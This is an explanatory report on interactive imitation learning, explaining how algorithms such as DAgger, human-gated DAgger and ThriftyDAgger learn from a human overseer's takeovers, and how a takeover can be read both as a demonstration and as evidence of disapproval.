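# Learning from human interventions: the takeover as demonstration and disapproval

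## What does it mean to learn from a person who watches and takes over?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from examples of someone doing it. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily explain, such as judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (2026). In the simplest version, a person gives all the demonstrations before the machine trains on the recordings. Interactive imitation learning keeps the person involved after that. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes the usual routine. Engineers pre-train the machine on demonstrations and let it act in the real world, while a human teacher corrects its errors as they occur. The machine then trains on the corrections.

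A person can correct a machine by watching it, taking control when something goes wrong and handing control back afterwards. This report calls the person the overseer and the machine the learner. Research papers call the takeover an intervention, and many call the overseer "the expert" because they assume the person's skill is close to optimal. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, argue that takeovers come naturally to people because human apprenticeship often works the same way, and they compare the overseer's job to minding a car on cruise control.

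A takeover gives the learner a short sample of better behaviour. It also suggests that the behaviour just before it was not good enough.

### States, actions and values

Let's say the learner is a small car in a corridor. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, which here means its distance from each wall and the direction it points. A real robot often has only a camera image, which may not show the full state. The car's *action* is what it does next, here a steering angle. A *policy*, usually written π, is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each state. In current systems, it is typically a neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in it.

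A *reward* is a number that scores a step. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a reward that is large while a robot stays near its intended path and small when it strays. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Imitation learning often has to do without a reward, because tasks like driving or tying a knot are far easier to demonstrate than to score with a formula.

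A *value function* adds up rewards over the future:

V(s) = expected total reward from state s onward, if the learner follows π

Q(s, a) = the same total, if the learner first takes action a in state s and follows π after that

The difference between reward and value matters for takeovers because an overseer who grabs the wheel before a crash is reacting to something like value. A car pointing at a wall from half a metre away has not hit anything yet, so its reward at that step may be fine, but its value is low because a crash is coming. If steering hard left would still save the car, Q is high for that action and low for the others. Some papers count costs instead of rewards, in which case lower numbers are better.

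### Copying an expert

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy π to predict the expert's action a from the state s. In the common probabilistic form, training maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs, so that the policy assigns high probability to what the expert did.

Cloning can work remarkably well. One early success that Osa and colleagues cite is ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project from 1988, in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to turn road images into steering commands and went on to drive a vehicle across North America. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies now use a variant of cloning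 that predicts a short run of actions, a "chunk", instead of one action at a time.

In an ordinary supervised problem such as labelling photographs, a mistake doesn't affect the next input, but a car that steers slightly wrong gets a different next state. In the corridor, an expert who keeps to the middle leaves recordings of the middle and almost none from beside the wall. The learner copies well but not perfectly, so sooner or later it ends up a little off-centre, where it has fewer examples. It makes a somewhat larger error there, which takes it further out, where it has fewer examples still. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, describes the same slide into increasingly unfamiliar states. The mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets is called *covariate shift*, and the resulting build-up of errors is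 called *compounding error*.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained controllers to imitate an expert in two video games and found that more of the same demonstrations did not help. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they used a human expert's laps to train a simple controller to steer from screen images. The track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from the controller's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well back. The cloned controller sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner never got into.

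### How fast errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage, and the 2011 paper restates it. Let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states *the expert* visits. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

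The bound grows with the square of T because one slip can affect every later step. The learner can make its first slip at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε each time. After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε does not limit its error rate, so the bound has to allow the full loss of 1 for each of up to T remaining steps. Multiplying T chances to slip by ε and by T steps of full loss gives T²ε.

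If a learner agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time (ε = 0.01) over a run of T = 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100. Since no step can cost more than 1, that means failure at every step. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. At the same error rate, shorter runs have much lower bounds, 25 for 50 steps and 1 for 10 steps.

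The worst case really is that bad. Ross and Bagnell constructed an imitation problem in which the cloned policy's cost is exactly (1 − εT) × J(expert) + T²ε. With the numbers above, the first term is zero and the total is 100. Ross and colleagues also cite a less extreme example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction becomes the input for the next. For the same T and ε, the formula they quote gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the errors were independent. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

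The bound is only an upper limit, though, and later theory has moved it in both directions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss described above. They proved that for a deterministic expert, the gap in total reward between expert and learner grows at most in proportion to T, provided that the learner uses one policy for all time steps and that some setting of this policy reproduces the expert exactly. If the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range however long the run is, the bound does not depend on T. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap likewise did not grow with T. They also showed that, under the same assumptions, asking the expert for help during learning has no general advantage over cloning.

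Much depends on the assumption that the learner could, with enough data, copy the expert perfectly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in partially observable tasks, where the learner does not see the full state, and finds that cloning's errors grew strongly with the horizon. That evidence suggests the cause is more likely a policy that cannot represent the expert than a shortage of demonstrations. Such a mismatch is hard to avoid with human experts, because they remember what they did a moment ago, while most robot policies use only the last frame or two. Lazzati and colleagues describe people who pause for several steps at a drawer handle before pulling, perhaps to check their grip. The image does not change during the pause, so a policy that reacts only to the current image cannot learn how long to wait.

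Steering brings a further difficulty because a steering angle can take any value in a range. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. Their result covers learned policies that are also smooth and simple. Chunked actions can avoid this exponential growth, and so can demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states. If the system is unstable, so that small disturbances grow, they found that no method can avoid the exponential growth by learning from recorded demonstrations alone.

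In practice, compounding error does not explain every failure of a cloned robot. On a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured an average success rate of 68.9 percent for policies that choose one action at a time and 89.2 percent for policies that choose a chunk of several. Compounding error accounts for part of that gap. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tried to separate the causes on a simulated furniture-assembly task. Measures against compounding error changed the benefit of long chunks, but much less than replacing the expert with one that reacts only to the present state did.

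Demonstrations leave a gap in the data because they cover the states the expert visits, while the learner reaches others. In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed filling this gap with DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. A takeover also provides expert actions in such states, and the overseer has to act only when it seems worthwhile.

### Twelve steps in a corridor

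Here is a complete run of the small car, short enough to follow step by step.

| Steps | Who drives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Learner | The car drifts toward the wall |
| 8 to 10 | Overseer | The overseer steers it back toward the middle |
| 11 and 12 | Learner | The car drives on; the overseer watches and does not touch the controls |

Spencer and colleagues describe a similar case in which a human rally driver senses a skid, takes over, recovers the car and returns control to the learner. Gating is the rule for who is in control at each step. Both cases are human-gated because the person makes that decision, whereas in a robot-gated system the machine decides when to ask for help.

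The record of this run contains four things a learning algorithm might use. One is the steps before the takeover, 1 to 7, which ended somewhere the overseer would not let the car stay. The record does not mark which step was the mistake; the steering at step 4 may have done the harm, and step 7 may have been only the last chance to notice.

The overseer also chose when to take the wheel, after step 7 rather than step 5 or step 9. A person's timing can imply a judgement of how a robot is doing, as *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues from earlier work on human feedback. The timing is an imprecise signal because people need time to react. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study of takeovers in driving, allows for this delay by placing the start of the bad stretch shortly before the takeover.

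Steps 8 to 10 contain the corrective actions, which are three steering angles that a person chose in states near the wall. An expert who always kept to the middle would never have recorded them.

The last group is steps 11 and 12, which the overseer left alone. The overseer could have taken over and did not, which suggests that the driving was at least tolerable. Steps 1 to 7 strictly belong in this group too, since the overseer let each of them pass at the time, but the takeover at step 8 casts doubt on the later ones. The record contains no such reason to doubt steps 11 and 12.

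Welte and Rayyes divide human feedback into corrective feedback, which tells a learner how to improve, and evaluative feedback, which tells it how well it is doing. The record of the corridor run doesn't label which is which. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that most interactive methods train only on what the overseer did while in control and ignore the signal in the rest. On the corridor run, such a method would keep three steps and discard nine. Whether the nine are worth keeping depends on which parts of the record show the learner what to do and which parts judge what it has already done.

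## What do DAgger and human-gated DAgger record, and what do they discard?

Ross and colleagues run DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in rounds of four steps:

1. Drive with a mixed policy. At each step the expert's action controls the car with probability β, and the learner's action with probability 1 − β.
2. Have the expert label every state of the run with the action they would take there, whoever was driving.
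3. Add these labelled states to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the learner on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

In the first round β is 1, so the expert drives alone and the result is plain behavioural cloning. After that, β either drops straight to zero or shrinks by a fixed factor each round. After the last round, DAgger keeps the policy that did best in validation.

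Some expert driving can help early on, because a poor policy wastes time in states that a better one would never visit. In Super Mario Bros., with β at zero from the second round, many of the early labels came from Mario being stuck in one spot. Halving β each round got him unstuck, and the average distance rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,200 long. In the kart game, the cloned controller kept falling off the track, but DAgger's controller stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each.

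DAgger's guarantee depends on its being a "no-regret" method, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. It has this property because it retrains on the data from all rounds, not only the latest.

### The guarantee and the number u

Let ε now be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the states *the learner* visits. Cloning's ε came from the expert's states. Ross and colleagues prove that

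J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

and that DAgger, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, finds a policy with

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1)

In the second bound, ε is the error of the best policy in hindsight over all rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T.

The number u is an upper bound on the damage from one wrong action. If Q*(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and letting the expert drive from then on, then Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, expert's action) is at most u for every action and every state the learner can reach.

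The proof replaces expert steps with learner steps one at a time. It starts with a 100-step run driven entirely by the expert, whose average cost is J(expert). The learner then takes step 1 and the expert the other 99, then the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the learner drives the whole way. The runs before and after each replacement differ only in who acts at one step, since the learner drives up to that point in both and the expert finishes both. If the two would choose the same action there, the cost doesn't change; otherwise it rises by at most u. They differ with probability ε on average, so each replacement adds at most uε on average. A run of T steps takes T replacements, which together add at most uTε.

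With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 2 if u is 2. If u is 100, the extra cost can reach 100, as in the cloning bound. A small u means the expert can recover quickly. In the middle of the corridor, a bad steer takes a couple of steps to correct, but beside the wall it may cause a crash that ruins the rest of the run. DAgger's ε may also be larger than cloning's, since the learner has to agree with the expert over a wider range of states.

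So u evaluates the learner's actions by measuring how much worse a wrong action is than the right one. DAgger's labels don't record this. Suppose the expert's label is "ten degrees left" at both step 4 and step 7 of the corridor run, and the learner went straight both times. This was harmless at step 4 but nearly put the car into the wall at step 7. DAgger stores the same label for both steps and counts the two errors as equal.

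### Recording the cost as well

Treating all errors as equal can lead to a very bad policy. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car learning to drive along a cliff. If the car drives off immediately, the expert becomes easy to imitate, because from then on the expert's label is always "go straight". A learner scored only on agreement with the expert could therefore settle on driving off the cliff.

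Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records the cost. The learner drives up to a randomly chosen step t and tries some action a. The expert then takes control and drives to the end, and the algorithm stores the total cost from step t onward as an estimate of Q*(s, a). After many runs, it trains the learner to choose actions with a low Q*. As the rounds go on, the guarantee approaches J(expert) + Tε, where ε is now the extra cost of the best available policy's choices rather than a rate of disagreement. The guarantee doesn't need a separate u because the recorded costs already reflect how severe each mistake is.

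In an AggreVaTe run, the learner drives first and the expert finishes, as in a run with a takeover. But AggreVaTe picks the moment of the handover at random, so the handover implies nothing about the learner's driving, and the only judgement comes from the cost that follows.

This information takes many runs to collect because, unless the expert can state the cost directly, a whole run yields one number where DAgger would get T labels. The cost must also be measurable. Ross and Bagnell describe another problem, which arises when the expert is much better than the learner can ever be. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. The expert handles the short road easily, so that road has a low Q*, and AggreVaTe steers the learner onto it, where the learner will fall.

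A learner can still get information from costs that it can't get from action labels. Foster and colleagues constructed two-step problems in which AggreVaTe matches the expert after a handful of runs, while methods that see only the expert's actions need more runs the more complex the expert's behaviour is. The complicated part of that behaviour doesn't affect the reward, but only a learner that sees values can find this out. Foster and colleagues describe such constructions as somewhat contrived.

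### When do labels beat demonstrations?

Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, interactive labels have no general advantage over cloning, although the T² in the cloning bound and the T in DAgger's suggest that they should always do better. Even if a mistake can never add more than 1 to the learner's gap to the expert, every interactive method has some problem on which that gap is at least proportional to T/n after n labelled runs, and cloning already achieves that rate.

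That result is measured in whole runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead, which is a closer measure of the time a person spends. Their algorithm, STAGGER, takes one random state from each of the learner's runs, gets a label for it and updates the learner before the next run, so each label is for a state reached by the newest version. In DAgger, the expert labels a thousand states of a run before the learner is updated.

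They write μ for the quantity called u above, measured in reward. Let R be the largest possible total reward for a run, B the number of policies the learner can choose from, and C the price of an interactive label relative to one recorded step of a demonstration. For the price of N interactive labels, the gaps to the expert are at most of the order of

STAGGER: μT log B / N

cloning: RT log B / (CN)

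STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. If a run can earn at most 100 and no mistake loses more than 2, the break-even value of C is about 50 recorded steps per label. If a single mistake can lose the whole run's reward, μ equals R and the advantage disappears. In simulations with four walking and running robots, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, but its gains were smaller on the easier ones.

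Combining demonstrations with interactive labels can work better than using either alone. In an example by Li and Zhang, a car drives along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally it slides onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area that the expert never visits. A learner trained only on demonstrations hasn't learned how to leave the rest area. A learner trained only on interactive labels keeps going over the cliff before it learns to drive along the edge. With both, a modest number of demonstrations teaches the learner to drive along the edge, and a few labels then teach it to leave the rest area.

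These proofs assume discrete actions and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. For continuous actions such as steering, Simchowitz and colleagues found that their lower bounds on cloning's error hold even if the demonstrations are infinitely long. Interaction can also help when there are several learners, because one player's deviation can take the others to states missing from the recordings. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives an interactive algorithm for such settings whose data requirement grows as 1/ε² for a target error ε, compared with 1/ε⁸ for the best earlier guarantee. It also shows grid worlds where cloning fails to learn.

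None of this theory covers takeovers. In STAGGER, the expert labels individual states on request. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrective driving may take less effort than labelling the same states one by one, but they leave the analysis of that effort to future work.

### Why people label badly without control

DAgger needs an expert that can give the right action at any moment while the learned policy drives. A planning program can do this easily, but people find it hard.

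With β at 0, the person's steering has no effect on the vehicle. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people steer by watching how the vehicle responds and adjusting, which they can't do here. With β between 0 and 1, control switches back and forth at random, which feels to the driver like a lag in the steering. People tend to compensate for a lag by overcorrecting, and the paper compares this to pilots who make an aircraft oscillate by fighting its motion too hard. It adds that switching between two drivers can make a vehicle unstable even if each would be stable alone.

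Raising β gives the person more control, but it also moves the training data back toward the expert's own states, and at β = 1 DAgger becomes behavioral cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good compromise always exists.

### Human-gated DAgger

In human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the overseer thinks it has entered an unsafe part of the road. The overseer then takes full control for as long as they want, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner.

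Kelly and colleagues call the states the overseer considers safe the *permitted set*, P. Nobody writes this set down, and it exists only in the overseer's judgement. The gating function is

g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and 0 if x is in P

where x is the full state. The overseer drives when g is 1 and the learner drives when g is 0. The learner gets only an observation o of the state, such as its distance from the lane edges, while the person may see a good deal more. Each round adds these pairs to the training data:

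{(o, overseer's action) for every step with g(x) = 1}

Training starts from a cloned policy. After each round, the learner retrains on all the pairs collected so far. Every pair comes from a person who had uninterrupted control, so the labels should be as natural as ordinary driving.

This dataset excludes the steps the learner drove before and after the takeover. The table below lists what the three algorithms would keep from the corridor run. The AggreVaTe row applies if the random handover fell after step 7.

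| Algorithm | What it keeps from the twelve steps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | All 12 states, each with the expert's action | What the learner did, and how bad it was |
| AggreVaTe | The state and action at step 7, with the cost from there to the end | The other 11 steps as separate examples |
| Human-gated DAgger | The 3 states from steps 8 to 10, with the overseer's steering | Steps 1 to 7, 11 and 12 |

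Human-gated DAgger does keep one more number from each takeover. The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained for the same task, which is an idea from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and to disagree in unfamiliar ones. Kelly and colleagues compute the variance of the networks' outputs for steering and for speed, and combine the two variances into one number they call *doubt*:

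doubt(o) = √(variance of steering² + variance of speed²)

Whenever the overseer takes over, the algorithm logs the doubt. At the end, it sets a threshold τ to the mean of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, for example, τ would be the average doubt at the last ten. The later takeovers matter more because they interrupted policies closer to the final one. The states with doubt at or below τ are an estimate of the permitted set.

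This is an early use of a takeover's timing as a judgement. The person can't see the learner's uncertainty and reacts only to the road, yet the timing of their takeover determines how much uncertainty counts as acceptable. That threshold is used only to predict where the finished policy will be safe, and has no effect on how the learner drives. The policy learns from the corrections alone, and theorists have since proved that a learner trained this way can fail to avoid takeovers.

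### The driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with a parked car about every 30 metres, in a randomly chosen lane. The learner had to weave between the parked cars without leaving the road. Cloning, DAgger and human-gated DAgger all started from the same 10,000 human labels and then added five rounds of 2,000, except that the last human-gated round had fewer because the learner seldom needed help by then.

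In simulation, the human-gated learner improved faster and more steadily than the other two, on both collisions and road departures. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds. Its β started at 0.85 and fell by 15 percent a round, so by the fifth round the person's steering took effect only 44 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the lag the person felt had begun to make the labels worse, but they didn't measure label quality directly.

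They also tested whether τ was meaningful by starting the trained policy in states on either side of the threshold. All the starting states came from the same moderate range of angles and speeds.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt at or below τ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above τ | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The difference is large, and comes from a threshold, τ, that nobody set by hand. Across 40 other random layouts, τ was also close to the best possible threshold for telling free road from obstacles and roadside.

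Another test used a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Over about a kilometre, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving for firm conclusions, and a difference of one collision could easily be luck. They also say that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

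### Letting the machine ask

Human gating requires someone to watch all the time, which becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots. Robot-gated methods avoid this and differ mainly in what triggers the robot's request for help. *CubeDAgger* (2025) presents a recent robot-gated method and describes the DAgger family as a single loop, in which one line determines whether the robot executes the expert's action or the learner's.

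In EnsembleDAgger, the learner acts only if its action is close to the expert's and its uncertainty is low. Menda and colleagues added the second condition because the same deviation can be harmless on an open road and dangerous beside a wall. Uncertainty tends to be higher in unfamiliar states, which are more likely to be dangerous because experts tend to avoid danger. The expert must still provide an action for comparison, even when the learner drives.

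SafeDAgger, an earlier method by Zhang and Cho, avoids this by training a classifier to predict when the two would disagree, but in practice it often switches control back and forth. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measures the burden this puts on the person in units of time. If each switch takes L units and each action takes one, ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20 units, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4L + 20. LazyDAgger therefore returns control only when the gap between the learner's action and the person's is well below the level that triggered the request. It also adds noise to the person's actions so that the corrections cover more states. In three simulated tasks, with trained programs as supervisors, it switched about 60 percent less often than SafeDAgger.

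Some familiar situations are still hard, such as threading a ring onto a peg. Later that year, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm that requests help in states that are either novel or risky. Novelty is again disagreement within an ensemble. For risk, the algorithm learns a value function that estimates the chance of finishing the task, discounted for delay, and subtracts that estimate from 1. The value function is trained on whether runs reach the goal, which the system must be able to detect. The user sets a budget, such as requests at 1 percent of steps, and the algorithm sets its thresholds to match.

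On a simulated ring-and-peg task, the trained ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for human-gated DAgger and 24 for cloning. This comparison somewhat favours ThriftyDAgger because its supervisor gave more help, about 44 actions per successful training run compared with 20 under human gating. On a real cable-routing task, where the two methods received similar amounts of human help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and human-gated DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. The case for robot gating is stronger when each person supervises several robots. Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots, which completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with human gating. With ThriftyDAgger, the volunteers also played a memory game between requests for help.

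More recent work tries to predict when a person would have taken over. AIM, the method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), starts with one or two runs of human gating. It then trains a function to give −1 to the human's actions and +1 to learner actions that differ from them by more than a set amount. A second training term spreads these scores backward along each run so that the learner can request help before it makes a mistake. The learner's scores fall as it comes to act like the human.

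Cai and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover effort and learning efficiency. In a driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert attention for each method, AIM's policy succeeded in 82 percent of test runs and ThriftyDAgger's in 58 percent. Human-gated DAgger's policy succeeded in 61 percent, but it received only about 900 corrective actions because the time the expert spent watching also counted toward its 2,000 steps. The experts in all these tests were trained neural networks that took over whenever the learner's action differed too much from their own. AIM therefore learned to predict a rule the researchers had written, and they did not test whether it can predict when real people take over.

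Robot gating also changes what the learner can infer from a handover. If the machine had requested help after step 7 of the corridor run, the record would look the same, but the person would never have decided that the driving was bad, and might have been happy to let it continue. Under ThriftyDAgger, the frequency of requests is little evidence of quality either, since the thresholds are set to produce roughly the rate the user chose, whether the learner is good or poor. The learner also can't draw conclusions from steps 11 and 12, because the person may have gone back to a memory game and not seen them. It can still copy the corrective actions at steps 8 to 10, but it has to infer any disapproval from how far they differ from what it would have done.

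## How can one takeover be both a demonstration and a disapproval?

After a takeover, a learner can aim to do what the overseer would do (imitation) or what the overseer would rate highly (approval). The corrective actions at steps 8 to 10 of the corridor run show what the overseer would do. The takeover itself is evidence about approval, because the overseer probably wouldn't have interrupted driving they thought well of.

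In *Abstract approval-direction*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a simple approval-seeking agent, which picks the action its human operator would consider best on reflection. This agent has to know how the operator would rate actions, including ones the operator would never take, whereas an imitator needs only examples of what the operator does.

### Where imitation and approval come apart

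People mostly do what they think best, so imitating them and doing what they approve of usually lead to the same behaviour. The two differ when someone can judge better than they can act. A passenger who has never driven can see that the car is drifting toward a wall. If the passenger grabs the wheel, the car was probably in trouble, but the passenger's steering is a poor guide to getting out of it. Christiano notes in *Against mimicry* that robots already do many tasks that a person controlling them by hand would find very difficult.

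They also differ when the learner can't do what the person does. Christiano imagines someone teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it is very good at knocking them over the way a person would. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person fails in 5 percent of trials and never stacks slowly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly. Anyone asked to rate the two results would prefer the slow stack.

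In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a related problem with an algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. The algorithm looks for a rule that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's, trains the learner to pass as the expert under that rule, and repeats. In a video game where the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot, the algorithm may settle on the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in some other way. Christiano suggests that the human should look at the rule and stop collecting stars. He adds that the algorithm can never outperform the expert and will copy the expert's quirks, although an expert who works with AI assistants could set a much higher standard.

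Approval, by contrast, fails when the overseer doesn't understand the plan they are rating. The essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and proposes an experiment in terms its supervisor has never heard of. A perfect imitator would not propose such a plan unless the supervisor could have. For Christiano, the main attraction of imitation is that a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, but he warns that this guarantee disappears once the copy is imperfect. Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more confident. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten human survival, and explain why they think each one is mistaken.

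### An act as a choice from a set of options

A learner can use a takeover as both a demonstration and a disapproval if it treats the takeover as evidence about the reward the person has in mind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model many kinds of human behaviour toward a robot as a choice from a set of options, which is often implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was probably better than what it was about to do.

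The probability that a person chooses option c, if the reward function is r, is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The function ψ, called the *grounding*, turns each option into a trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or the press of a button. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person picks at random. At β = 1 an option worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 3 it is about 20 times as likely. Jeon and colleagues show that this formula adds the fewest further assumptions if all one knows is how far the person falls short of the best option on average.

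The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function, multiplies each one by the chance that the person would have acted as they did under that function, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Kinds of feedback differ in their options and groundings:

| What the person does | Options | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
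| Corrects with a push | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Improves | The improved trajectory or the robot's own | The trajectory itself |
| Switches off | Switch off or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the rest of the planned path |

The switching-off row builds on the off-switch game, a small model of whether a robot would let a person turn it off.

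The size of the option set determines how much a learner can conclude. A learner that treats the corrective driving at steps 8 to 10 as a demonstration concludes that it was better than every other way of driving. Treating it as an improvement supports only the much weaker conclusion that it was better than what the learner was about to do, which is safer when the overseer is not an expert. Jeon and colleagues show the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The robot can learn from a demonstration that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have shown a path that ended elsewhere. It learns nothing about the goal from a correction, because every possible correction leads there.

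The framework also covers plain praise and punishment. Earlier experiments found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues ground a punishment in the trajectory the person had expected. On this reading, the same driving can draw disapproval from one overseer and not from another who expected less.

### A robot heads for a rug

Suppose a robot is about to drive across a rug while a person watches. The person can leave it alone, stop it, or take over and steer it round. The robot considers two possibilities equally likely at the start: either the rug matters to the person, or only speed does. With made-up rewards and β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

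| Option | Reward if the rug matters | Chance of this choice | Reward if only speed matters | Chance of this choice | New belief that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Stop | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Take over | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

If the rug matters, the chance of a takeover is the exponential of 2 divided by the sum of the exponentials of 0, 1 and 2, which is 7.39/(1 + 2.72 + 7.39) = 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. If only speed matters, the chance is 2.72/11.11, or 0.24. After a takeover, the probability that the rug matters is therefore 0.67/(0.67 + 0.24), or 0.73.

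Stopping the robot raises its belief that the rug matters exactly as much as taking over does, even though stopping shows it no way round the rug. The belief rises because the person chose to interfere. A takeover also gives the robot a path it can copy.

Leaving the robot alone is stronger evidence here than taking over. It lowers the belief from 0.50 to 0.12 because its reward depends most on what the person wants. That reward varies by two units, compared with one unit for stopping or taking over.

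### What silence is worth

That calculation assumes the person is always watching. Suppose they watch only half the time, and the robot knows this but can't tell when. If the rug matters, the chance of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.55, since a person who isn't watching is always silent. If only speed matters, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. After a silence, the belief that the rug matters falls only to 0.40.

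A takeover still raises it to 0.73, because inattention halves the chance of a takeover in both cases and leaves their ratio unchanged. A learner that doesn't know how closely anyone is watching can therefore trust a takeover more than the absence of one.

Repeated silences count as separate evidence only if the person's lapses of attention are independent. Suppose the robot crosses five such rugs and nobody interferes. If the person's attention varies independently from one rug to the next, the five silences lower the belief to 0.11, about as far as one silence from somebody who is certainly watching would. But if the person either watches all five crossings or is out of the room for all of them, the belief falls only to 0.47, because five silences in a row are mostly evidence that nobody is there. For the same reason, a learner can't treat a thousand steps without a takeover as a thousand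 separate approvals.

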